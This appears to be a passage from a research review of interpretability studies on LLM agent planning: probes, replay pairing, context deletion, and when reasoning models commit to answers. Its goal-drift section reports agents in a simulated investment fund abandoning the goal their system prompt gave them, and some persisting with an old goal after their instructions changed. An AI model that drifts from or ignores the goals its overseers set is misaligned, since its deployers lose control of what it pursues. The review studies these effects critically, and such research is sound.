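A decoder trained on the text of the grid would be a more direct comparison, and *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how much such a baseline can matter. Sion tried to decode the path a model had not taken, scoring a pair of cases as correct only if the probe got both right. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. A later experiment used pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice from the same options, but a different unchosen path continued.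 Anything that reads only the choice and the options must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. The probe's accuracy was 52.1%, too close to half to count as evidence that the model represented the alternative. Sion concludes only that this probe failed to find represented alternatives, not that the model had none.

### Whether the predicted moves form a plan

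The prompt that Arghal and colleagues print contains the rules and the current grid, but no earlier moves or reasoning. If each move starts from such a prompt, the activations at the first move that predict the fifth are gone by the second, and can affect later moves only through the agent's new position. The agent may still follow the predicted route, since it could work out the same plan again at each step.

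In a version with a locked door, for example, the agent had to fetch a key, open the door and then go to the goal, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The prompt showed at every step whether the agent was carrying the key, so it could work out which part of the task came next without remembering that it had planned to fetch the key.

Arghal and colleagues ran a patching experiment to test whether the model uses the information at the places they had probed. They made pairs of 7×7 grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed which moves were best. They kept only pairs where the model chose a best move on both grids, then copied activations from one run into the other. They tried this at all the grid tokens, at only the changed cells, and at the tokens they had probed before and after reasoning.

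Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only when applied to the grid tokens or the token just before the action. In 144 control cases, where the best move was the same on both grids, patching left the move unchanged, so the method doesn't simply disrupt the network.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread across many layers, so that a probe can read it from one layer but changing that layer alone has no effect. The written reasoning may also have contributed to the lack of effect, because the model could still read which move it had just argued for after a patch at the end of that reasoning.

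The successful patches provide little evidence about planning. Replacing the activations at every layer for the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid, and replacing them at every layer just before the action comes close to copying the decision. Both affect only the next move. A causal test of a multi-step plan would need to change the predicted fifth move while leaving the first four unchanged, and no experiment did this. In Sokoban, by contrast, researchers have written a different route into the network's state, and the agent followed it.

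### Predicting whether the code will work

Coding agents run longer and encounter more surprises. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 trajectories from two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The tasks came from SWE-Bench-Verified, which has 500 problems from real Python projects, and SWE-Bench-Pro, which has 731 problems in several programming languages. The agents attempted each task up to ten times. In a typical run, an agent read files, edited the code, ran tests and revised its changes. The median run had 52 steps.

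After every edit, the researchers saved the program and tested it for four properties:

- **Well-formedness:** the code parses or compiles.
- **Full correctness:** the code passes all of the benchmark's tests for the task.
- **Partial correctness:** fewer tests fail than at the start of the run.
- **Regression:** at least one test that passed at the start now fails.

Each result served as the label for every step until the next edit. The researchers saved hidden states from five of the model's 40 layers at every fifth token it wrote, and trained linear probes on them to predict the labels. They put all runs of the same task in either the training set or the test set, so a probe could not score well by recognising a task from training.

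The table gives the AUC of the best layer for the program as it currently stands.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored about 0.50. Without retraining, the full-correctness probes at the best layers still scored between about 0.65 and 0.78 on the other benchmark.

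On SWE-Bench-Pro, a well-formedness probe on Laguna's first layer scored 0.76, nearly as high as the probe on the best layer. The first layer has done very little computation, so the probe may mostly recognise the programming language, which would help if code in some languages fails to compile more often. This would also explain why the well-formedness probes dropped close to chance on the other benchmark. This explanation fits the full-correctness probes less well, because they improved markedly between the first layer and the middle of the network.

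The researchers then trained probes to predict the same properties $k$ steps later. Each probe reads a hidden state from step $s$ and predicts $y_{s+k}$, the label at step $s+k$. They trained a separate probe for each distance $k$, up to 50 steps. To compare the same hidden states at every distance, they left out the last 50 steps of each run, which excluded runs shorter than 50 steps entirely. About 54% of the runs were long enough to use.

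For full correctness in Laguna-XS.2, the AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 at 25 steps on SWE-Bench-Verified, and from about 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-Bench-Pro. The curves then levelled off at around 0.52 and 0.60 and stayed there up to 50 steps. The researchers repeated the experiment with distances of up to 15 steps, which let them include nearly all the runs, and the curves had the same shape.

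Silva and colleagues conclude that coding agents represent programs they have not yet written, up to roughly 25 steps ahead, and call this reach the agent's "latent programming horizon". They acknowledge they haven't shown that the agent uses this information.

### What the word "horizon" covers

The label at step $s+k$ describes the latest edit up to that step, which the agent may have already made by step $s$. If the agent edits the code at step 20 and not again until step 40, the labels for steps 20 to 39 are identical. A probe that reads the program's current state at step 22 will then "predict" its state at step 35 equally well. Edits are rare, with a median of two per run, so this must happen often.

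Silva and colleagues don't discuss this objection. It follows from how they assigned the labels, and the estimate below is a rough check and not a result from their paper. Suppose a probe can read only the current label. Suppose also that every edit replaces this label with a new one drawn at random, with the same overall share of correct programs. If $q_k$ is the probability that the agent makes no edit in the next $k$ steps, then

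$$\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5 = q_k\,(\mathrm{AUC}_0 - 0.5)$$

The probe's advantage over guessing is proportional to the chance that the label has not changed. Laguna's median run on SWE-Bench-Verified had 2 edits in 55 steps. If edits are equally likely at every step, the chance that the label is unchanged after 25 steps is $q_{25} = (1 - 2/55)^{25}$, or about 0.40. The median run on SWE-Bench-Pro had 4 edits in 56 steps, which gives about 0.16.

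| Benchmark | AUC for the current program | AUC expected at 25 steps without foresight | AUC measured at 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| SWE-Bench-Pro | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Label persistence alone could explain the whole result on SWE-Bench-Verified. It explains only part of the result on SWE-Bench-Pro, though this estimate is rough and could be too high or too low. Long runs probably contain more edits than the median run, which would lower the expected values. But many edits leave a broken program broken, so the label often stays the same after an edit, which would raise the expected values.

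The agent's progress through the run could also help the probe. Before the first edit, partial correctness and regression are false by definition, and full correctness is almost certainly false too, since the task is to fix something. The runs had a limit of 100 steps, so excluding the last 50 leaves at most the first 50, when many agents are still reading files. A probe that detects whether the agent has started editing would beat chance without any information about the quality of the code.

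The flat part of the curve suggests a third explanation, task difficulty. A plan should become harder to read with distance, but a task's difficulty stays the same. If a probe can read difficulty from the hidden states, it can predict failure at any distance, which would produce a plateau above 0.5. Splitting the data by task doesn't prevent this, because a probe can learn general signs of difficulty, such as a vague bug report or a large project, that also appear in new tasks.

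Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because it breaks every connection between the hidden states and the labels, including those through difficulty, progress and the current state of the program. The drop to 0.50 shows only that the probe's accuracy depends on some real connection.

The four properties also describe how good the program is, not what the agent will change. Even if a probe predicted perfectly that the tests will pass in 25 steps, we couldn't tell from it which file the agent is going to edit. An agent presumably doesn't plan to break a test, so a probe that predicts regressions measures something closer to a forecast than an intention. Labels such as the next file the agent edits or the order of its tool calls would be closer to a plan.

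### Separating a run's future from its task

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested the task-difficulty explanation on the SWE-Bench-Verified runs that Silva and colleagues had collected. They tried to predict whether a run would succeed, and scored the predictions with both a pooled AUC, which compares successful and failed runs from all tasks, and a within-task AUC, which compares only runs of the same model on the same task.

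Pooled and within-task AUC can differ widely. In one of their examples, an agent attempted two tasks ten times each and solved the first task in nine runs and the second in one. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9 has a pooled AUC of 0.90, because it identifies the harder task. Its within-task AUC is exactly 0.50, because it gives all runs of a task the same score, so it can't separate failed runs from successful ones.

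The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states after the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth responses. The average within-task AUC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Only one of the Qwen probes, at 0.551, was reliably above chance. The same method reached an AUC of 1.00 when given a feature that encoded the outcome, so the probes could have found a strong signal. In the Laguna data, the researchers could rule out a within-task AUC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker effect.

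A predictor with only three inputs (the token position, its logarithm and the number of responses so far) had a higher pooled AUC than the best Laguna probe at all four points, by 0.03 to 0.09, but its within-task AUC was about 0.50. The hidden states also encoded the length of the run so far almost perfectly, and they encoded which project the agent was working on, so a probe for later correctness could have used either.

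This is good evidence that early hidden states carry more information about the task than about the particular attempt. It doesn't directly refute the look-ahead result, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome, not the state of the program $k$ steps later. They also used only the first ten responses and, to save memory, left out Laguna runs above 16,000 tokens, which probably removed many of the long runs that Silva and colleagues relied on. Differences between attempts may become clearer later in a run. On complete runs from the same collection, predictors using visible features such as message lengths and error words reached a within-task AUC of 0.656.

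### A cleaner test of look-ahead

A stricter test could use the existing data. It would take the probes that Silva and colleagues trained and score them only on cases where the label changes between step $s$ and step $s+k$. The later label is then always the opposite of the current one, so a probe that only reads the current state would rank the cases backwards and get an AUC below 0.5. A probe with information about the coming edit could score above 0.5. The test would have to use the original probes, because a new probe trained only on these cases could learn to read the current state and reverse it.

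Changed cases alone don't show how the probe handles edits that make no difference. A second comparison could therefore take failing programs that are about to be edited again and test whether the probe can distinguish edits that fix the program from edits that leave it broken. The current label is the same in both groups, so the probe can't use it to tell them apart, much as the model's choice is uninformative in Sion's paired worlds. Comparing only runs of the same task at similar steps would also remove most of the influence of difficulty and progress. The dataset has up to ten attempts per task, so it should contain some suitable pairs, though far fewer than its 22.4 million hidden states.

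Even then, the agent may already have written what it will do. If it has just written that the error comes from a missing check in a certain function, a reader can guess that the next edit will probably work. The probe would therefore have to outperform a text classifier that sees everything the agent has written and observed up to that point, with both tested on the same pairs.

Silva and colleagues propose steering the agent's activations along a probe's direction to test whether the agent also uses the information the probe decodes. For an edit several steps ahead, this test would again require keeping the text in between unchanged.

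## Whether a plan written early still affects later steps

An agent may write a plan at its second step and still be working on the task at its twentieth. One way to test whether the plan still matters by then is to delete it from the agent's history, but the agent may act differently as a result, which makes the runs with and without the plan hard to compare. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Don't Persist*, avoid this problem by replaying one recorded run, a method they call replay pairing.

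### How replay pairing works

1. The agent starts a task normally. At a chosen step, the researchers insert a message asking for its complete plan, and the agent writes one.
2. The agent continues with this request and reply in its context. At each step, the researchers save the hidden state $h_A$ at the last token position.
3. They replay the run without the plan exchange. The model receives the same actions and observations in the same order, which gives a second hidden state, $h_B$, at each step. They discard anything the model writes during the replay, so it can't take a different course.
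4. They compare the two hidden states at each step by computing

$$1-\cos(h_A,h_B)=1-\frac{h_A\cdot h_B}{\lVert h_A\rVert\,\lVert h_B\rVert}$$

This contrast is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The two histories are identical before the request for a plan, so the contrast measured there was 0 apart from rounding.

The contrast can fall even when the plan adds as much to the hidden state as before. A cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, and that angle shrinks when the part they share grows. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and was $(2,0)$ without the plan and $(2,2)$ with it. The cosine is 0.71, so the contrast is 0.29. A few steps later, new observations have raised the first number to 6 in both runs, so the states are $(6,0)$ and $(6,2)$. The cosine is now 0.95 and the contrast is 0.05, a drop of more than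 80%, although the plan still adds 2 to the second number.

### What happened in the Llama models

The main test used Llama-3.1-70B on 80 ALFWorld tasks, with the request for a plan at step two. The average contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second and about 0.027 by the fifth. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, tested on 20 tasks, it fell from 0.382 to about 0.035 by the fifth action. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that an agent answers by looking up several Wikipedia articles, the 70B model's contrast fell from 0.445 to 0.036 in one step.

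These drops look smaller as angles. A contrast of 0.453 corresponds to about 57 degrees and 0.110 to about 27, so this fourfold fall in contrast roughly halves the angle. At the fifth action the angle is still about 13 degrees. Mehta and Datta didn't measure how far an unrelated exchange of the same length turns the hidden state, so we can't judge whether 13 degrees is large.

They also trained a linear probe to predict the contrast from $h_A$ alone. In cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn for testing, it reached an $R^2$ of 0.875, meaning it accounted for about 88% of the variation. But the contrast depends heavily on how many steps have passed since the plan, and a probe can predict the step number from the same layer with an $R^2$ of 0.978. The first probe may therefore have detected mostly the number of steps elapsed. The researchers think it captures more than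 that, but acknowledge they haven't run the analysis that would separate the two. Any extra information may also be something other than the plan itself. For example, a longer plan probably causes a larger contrast, so a probe could do well by detecting the plan's length.

The first version of the paper also proposes using the probe to warn that an agent is about to depart from its plan. A language model judged that the agent did so in 31 of the 80 runs, and the probe raised an alarm an average of 4.45 steps before the departure. But the alarm goes off when the predicted contrast is low, and the contrast was usually low within a few steps of the plan. A timer set to go off two steps after every plan might have given as much warning. It would be useful to compare these alarms with those in the 49 runs where the agent kept to its plan.

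### Why a smaller contrast doesn't mean the plan is forgotten

At the first action, one history has the plan exchange near its end and the other doesn't contain it. One step later, both histories end with the same action and observation, and the text they share grows with every step after that. Almost any inserted exchange, even an irrelevant one, would probably produce a large contrast at the first action and a smaller one afterward.

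This could also explain the faster drop on HotpotQA, where a Wikipedia passage adds much more shared text than ALFWorld's one-line description of a countertop. Mehta and Datta suggest instead that the passages displace the plan quickly because they have little to do with it. Both explanations fit the numbers, and padding ALFWorld's observations to the length of a Wikipedia passage would help show which is right.

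The history without the plan can also still contain parts of it, because the agent may have repeated them in later text. Suppose the apple agent plans to use the microwave and then writes "I have the apple, now I need to heat it in the microwave" before its next action. This thought stays in the history when the plan is removed, so from then on the model can read about the microwave in both runs, and the contrast between them falls. The model might also work out the same plan from the goal when the original is missing, in which case both hidden states would contain it.

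Length and position also complicate the comparison. Without the plan exchange, the history is shorter, so every later token has an earlier position. These differences can produce a contrast even if the model ignores the plan. Mehta and Datta therefore treat the total as an upper limit on the effect of the plan's content. The content's effect could still exceed that limit, because the effects of content and length could pull the hidden state in opposite directions and partly cancel.

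A falling contrast also doesn't support the conclusion that the agent rereads its plan instead of storing it, because it is as much a problem for rereading as for storage. The plan's text remains in the first history throughout, so if the agent reread it at every step, the contrast should stay high. The agent might still reread the plan occasionally, or at tokens other than the one where the researchers saved the hidden state. But replay pairing doesn't test whether a plan outlasts its text, because the text is never removed from the run with the plan.

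### Reasoning models give a different curve

Reasoning models often restate a plan in the reasoning they write before each action, and this text also appears in the replay. Mehta and Datta studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. On five ALFWorld tasks, its contrast at the first action was only 0.022, compared with 0.099 for ordinary Llama-3.1-70B. (That 0.099 is itself puzzling, because the same Llama model averaged between 0.445 and 0.474 on each of the six task types in the main test.)

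They then deleted the earlier reasoning only from the history without the plan. The contrast rose to 0.058, which they interpret as recovering a plan signal that the repeated text had hidden. However, deleting text from only one history would probably increase the contrast whatever the text was about. They argue that a test on ordinary Llama, where the contrast changed by only 4.8%, rules out a general effect of removing reasoning, but ordinary Llama doesn't write these reasoning blocks, so there was nothing to delete. A better test would delete the reasoning from both histories, or delete only the parts that restate the plan.

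Across 15 tasks, the contrast in Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on rose from 0.030 at the second action to about 0.13 at the nineteenth. The plan may have mattered more as the run went on, or small differences between the runs may have accumulated. If the researchers had also deleted Qwen3's earlier reasoning from one history, the growing amount of missing text could produce the same curve. A rising contrast is no easier to interpret than a falling one, but it shows that rapid fading does not occur in all language model agents.

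### From "don't persist" to "fade fast"

The abstract of the paper's first version, titled *Plans Don't Persist* (June 2026), presents the falling contrast as evidence that ordinary agents do not carry plans forward as persistent state and depend on the plan staying in context. The body is more qualified. It states that the contrast mixes the plan's content with length and position, and it describes the claims as about representations, not behaviour.

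The revised version is titled *Plans Fade Fast*, a weaker claim that better describes the measurements in Llama, where the contrast falls quickly but doesn't disappear. It still isn't clear whether what fades is the plan itself or the effect of having recently added some text.

Attempts to use the measured signal to change behaviour also failed. When the researchers steered Llama-3.1-70B along the direction associated with the plan, it solved the task in 56.0% of runs, compared with 54.7% without steering, which is well within noise. Stronger steering slightly reduced success. Reminding the agent of its plan when the probe raised an alarm changed the number of solved tasks by at most one out of 30. These tests give no evidence that the size of the contrast affects the agent's performance.

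### What happens when the history is deleted

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so programs that run agents for a long time have to delete or summarise old steps. Mehta and Datta tested deletion separately from replay pairing. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 ALFWorld tasks five times each, with at most 20 steps per attempt. It succeeded in 56.7% of attempts with its full history, but in only 22.0% when the program kept just the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) and the last four messages.

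They present this as a consequence of losing the plan. But the agent did no better when the program deleted the same history and kept the plan:

| | Rest of the history kept | Only the last four messages kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plan kept | 56.7% | 20.7% |
| Plan deleted | not tested | 22.0% |

In a fourth condition, the program deleted the history but restored the plan whenever the probe raised an alarm, about six times per run. The success rate was 24.7%, not reliably different from 22.0%.

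Most of the damage must therefore come from something other than the missing plan. Four messages cover only about two steps, so the agent can no longer tell which cupboards it has searched or where it saw the apple. A plan to find an apple and heat it doesn't contain that information. Mehta and Datta also suggest the loss of recent observations and actions as the likely reason restoring the plan didn't help.

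The test also can't show that the plan is unimportant, because an agent that has lost its place may be unable to use even a good plan. Deleting only the plan, a combination missing from the table, would show what the plan contributes when the agent still has the rest of its history.

Summarizing earlier steps loses less information than deleting them. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, prompts the model to write a handoff note containing its progress, key decisions and remaining steps. The program then keeps the original task prompt, the note and the most recent step. This preserves the goal word for word, but only those parts of the plan that the model wrote into the note.

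Agents seem especially likely to lose instructions about how to work when their context is summarised. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents kept their goal and could recover their progress by rereading their files. But of three rules that existed only in the context, about one was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested 20 constraints from a simulated project, such as a client's decision against a certain database. After three rounds of summarising, the model got 46% of them right, compared with 100% when it had the full conversation. The paper calls this goal drift, but an agent that forgets that the client rejected a database can still be trying to build the same product.

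### Plans that remain in the context

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix software bugs. Its standard prompt contains a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and check the fix. The researchers tried deleting this plan, changing it, and repeating it every five steps, while leaving the rest of the context in place.

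Deleting the plan reduced success for all four models, though only slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which largely followed the same phases without being told to. Repeating the plan raised success for all four. This differs from the ALFWorld result, perhaps because the coding agent still had the observations it needed to use the plan.

The result is consistent with a plan losing influence as the context grows, but it doesn't show that this happens. A reminder might help by adding emphasis even if the plan's influence hadn't faded. Comparing it with a reminder of the same length that contains no plan would help to separate these explanations. The plan also came from the program's designers and was the same for every bug, so it is closer to a general procedure than to a plan the agent made for itself.

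Success rates can also change for reasons unrelated to planning. When Liu and colleagues removed only the reproduction phase from the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 tasks, and many of its runs ended early. A researcher who looked at just the success rate could mistake this for evidence that the model had depended on that part of the plan.

Agents often depart from their own plans, even when the plan is still in context. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task and then act one step at a time with that plan in context. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out, in order, every planned step that the researchers could check, even if it took other actions in between. On ALFWorld, only 21% to 27% of runs met this standard.

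The agents followed longer plans less often. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed plans of four or five steps in 36.7% of runs, and plans of six or seven steps in 21.4%. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, an agent with an 80% chance of carrying out each planned step in order would produce about the same figures. The plan's influence therefore needn't weaken over time to produce such a drop, because a longer plan has more steps at which the agent can depart from it. The share fell much more steeply for the other two models, from 36.5% to 9.5% for Qwen3.6-35B and from 49.6% to 4.8% for Gemma-4-26B. Fading influence could explain this, but so could harder tasks or sensible revisions, which the measure counts as failures if they change the order of the steps.

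### Experiments that could isolate the plan

Replay pairing would be more informative if the researchers replaced the plan with other text instead of only deleting it. Mehta and Datta list filler of equal length, shuffled plans and paraphrases among the controls they haven't yet run. Each comparison rules out a different explanation:

| Text used in place of the plan | What a different result would show |
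|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length | The effect isn't only due to length, position or an extra exchange |
| The same planned steps in shuffled order | The order of the steps matters, not just the words |
| A paraphrase of the plan | The exact wording matters, not just the meaning |
| An equally good plan with one different choice | That particular choice matters |

The last comparison is the strongest test of a plan's influence. Suppose the kitchen has two side tables and the goal allows the apple to go on either. One agent's plan names the left table and the other's names the right. Both agents then receive the same recorded actions and observations until the apple is hot. If each agent is more likely to choose the table in its own plan, the plan must be responsible, because neither the goal nor the situation favours one table. The recorded thoughts must not mention the choice, and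 the researchers should measure the probability of going to each table, which is a better measure of behaviour than a cosine.

This would show that the plan still matters while its text is available. To test whether the plan can affect later steps without its text, researchers would have to hide the text after the model has read it. They could let the model process the plan and the next few steps normally, then block attention to the plan's tokens while keeping the cached activations at all later positions, which the model computed when it could still see the plan. For comparison, the model would process the same later text with the plan's tokens hidden from the start but their positions kept. If the model still tends to choose the planned table only in the first case, the activations of later tokens have preserved the plan. Rereading couldn't explain the difference, because the same text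 would be available in both cases.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) has a design closer to this than the ALFWorld deletion test does. It takes one decision point from a recorded run and gives the model a summary, a shortened history or the full history. It then samples 24 next actions in each condition without carrying any out, so the runs never diverge. Agents given the summary more often kept working when they should have stopped.

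The summary alters much more than just the plan, and the experiments don't fully separate the effects of missing information from those of a distorted account of progress or poor use of the information that remains. Changing only the plan in the same design would be a good test. It would need many decision points, because an estimate from 24 samples can easily be off by 10 percentage points.

### Keeping a goal over a long run

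A goal is an outcome, and a plan is a way to reach it. An agent can keep its goal but abandon its plan, or follow an old plan after its goal has changed. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the agent then received news articles and emails that pressured it to maximise profits instead. The researchers compared its purchases with those of an agent under no pressure. If the agent under no pressure spent 80% of its budget on stocks that fit the goal and the pressured agent spent 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

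When the system prompt simply stated a goal of maximising profits, scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more forceful instruction to pursue only that goal greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. In general, the agents were worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. An agent that buys low-emission stocks but keeps its oil shares may have the right goal but no plan for undoing its earlier decisions.

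Arike and colleagues also ran a version of the equal-length control that replay pairing lacks, replacing the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the original instruction alone doesn't explain it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business. The agents' breakdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up.

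Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless text. Drift rose with the number of meaningless responses, which suggests that models tend to repeat the patterns in their history. But the test exaggerates drift, because an agent that copies nonsense can't use the trading tools and automatically gets a high drift score. Most of the correlations that would support the repetition explanation were also not statistically significant.

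Newer models drift less by themselves but can still continue another model's drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested several in the same simulation and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Many continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the versions they tried. Some of the others identified the right goal but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients, most of the models recovered.

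In the most relevant experiment, Menon and colleagues had models maximise profits for 15 steps, then edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. Although the old instruction was no longer in the context, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on was much better at adopting the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

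The old goal could still influence the models through the record of what they had done to pursue it. A deleted plan can influence an agent in the same way if the researcher leaves the actions and thoughts that followed from it. For example, an agent whose plan was deleted still has a record that it picked up an apple and walked towards the microwave.

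## How a reasoning model settles on an answer and changes it

A language model reasoning about a question can change its approach even when it receives no new information. It may write "wait", reject what it has just concluded and try something else. These changes are easier to study than changes in an agent's plan, because the model writes all the text itself and usually ends with a single answer.

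But the word "wait" is weak evidence that anything has changed. After writing it, the model may change its answer, change its method, or keep both. Only a change of method resembles the revision an agent makes when it goes to the stove instead of the microwave.

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The table shows an invented example of its reasoning. After each sentence, a researcher interrupts the model and makes it answer at once.

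| Last sentence before the interruption | Forced answer | Probability of that answer | Probability of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning yet) | 8 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1. "I'll count the multiples of 3 and of 5 and add them." | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2. "There are 6 and 4, which makes 10." | 10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 3. "Wait, 15 is on both lists, so I counted it twice." | 9 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 4. "That leaves 9." | 9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
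| 5. "Wait, 18 is a multiple of 3, since 3 × 6 = 18." | 9 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 6. "Listing them instead gives 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20." | 9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 7. "That is 9 numbers." | 9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

After the "wait" in sentence 3, the model corrects a mistake and reaches a new answer, but it keeps its original method. The "wait" in sentence 5 changes nothing. In sentence 6, the model switches to another method without expressing doubt, and its answer stays the same.

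### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used this procedure to look for commitment points, after which the answer no longer changes. They let the model finish its reasoning, then cut the text after each sentence $i$ and gave the model

$$X_i = P + C_i + S$$

Here $P$ is the question and $C_i$ is the reasoning up to the end of sentence $i$. The suffix $S$ closes the reasoning and starts a sentence for the model to complete with its answer, so the model has to answer from what it has written so far.

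The confidence $p_i$ is the highest probability that the model gives to any first token of the answer. Scalena and colleagues set a threshold halfway between the confidence without any reasoning, $p_0$, and the confidence after all of it, $p_n$:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

If the confidence is no higher than $\tau$, the model has no guess yet. If it is higher, the forced answer counts as a final guess when it matches the model's eventual answer, and as a mid-guess otherwise. In the invented example $\tau$ is 0.67, so the 10 after sentence 2 is a mid-guess and the 9 is a final guess from sentence 3 onwards.

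They place the commitment point at the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

This can go wrong if the model first becomes confident in a different answer. In the example, the probability of the forced answer rises most at sentence 2, when that answer is still 10, but the model settles on 9 at sentence 3, where the probability of 9 rises most. The formula uses the probability of the forced answer, although Scalena and colleagues elsewhere describe $p_i$ as the probability of the final answer. The difference may be small in practice. In the traces they kept for a later test, the model always gave its final answer when they cut the reasoning at the point they had found.

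The experiments used three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The questions were competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and graduate-level multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

The answer usually settled abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Depending on the dataset, this model's answer settled after 43% to 68% of its reasoning tokens, while the Gemma model's often settled after only 13% to 23%.

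These figures describe questions on which reasoning made a clear difference. Scalena and colleagues left out traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or in which its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5. They also removed cases where two different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420, because $p_i$ doesn't distinguish them. Including the questions that the model could answer immediately would probably make the average commitment point even earlier.

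### Doubt after the answer has settled

Scalena and colleagues tested whether words of doubt show that a model's answer is still open. They counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among their first three words, and found them about equally common before and after the commitment point. No word was consistently more common on one side in all three models, so a reader can't tell from "wait" alone whether the model is still working out its answer.

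The researchers also tested whether the reasoning after the commitment point affects the answer. In AIME traces from gpt-oss-20b, they changed some of the numbers by up to 5 and made the model answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the commitment point and showed the model only that part of the trace, it kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after that point and showed it the whole trace, it kept its original answer in 95% of runs. With half the numbers changed, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

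Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. This is too strong, because errors in the later text alone changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison between earlier and later errors also favours their conclusion, because the model could still read the correct numbers from before the commitment point when the later ones were wrong, but had no correct copy to read when the earlier ones were. A safer conclusion is that the later text usually doesn't change the answer but can if it contains enough errors. They acknowledge that this text may also have uses their test doesn't measure, such as helping the model in later turns of a conversation.

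### Reading commitment from hidden states

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of computation, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect, while the model is still writing, when it has committed to an answer. The probe takes as input the hidden state at the last token of the current sentence and a weighted mixture of the states from recent sentences, and predicts whether the model has no guess, a mid-guess or a final guess. The researchers trained it on MATH-500 and counted it as firing when it predicted a final guess twice in a row. The table gives the results on other MATH-500 questions.

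| Model | Fired too early | Never fired | Fired exactly at the commitment point | Median delay, as a share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% |

They also report detection rates of 92%, 62% and 98%, which they describe as the share of traces where the probe fired at the commitment point or within two sentences of it. That description is hard to reconcile with a median delay of 19% of the trace in Qwen3-14B. In their more detailed results, detections and early firings add up to 100%, so "detection" seems to include firing at any point after commitment.

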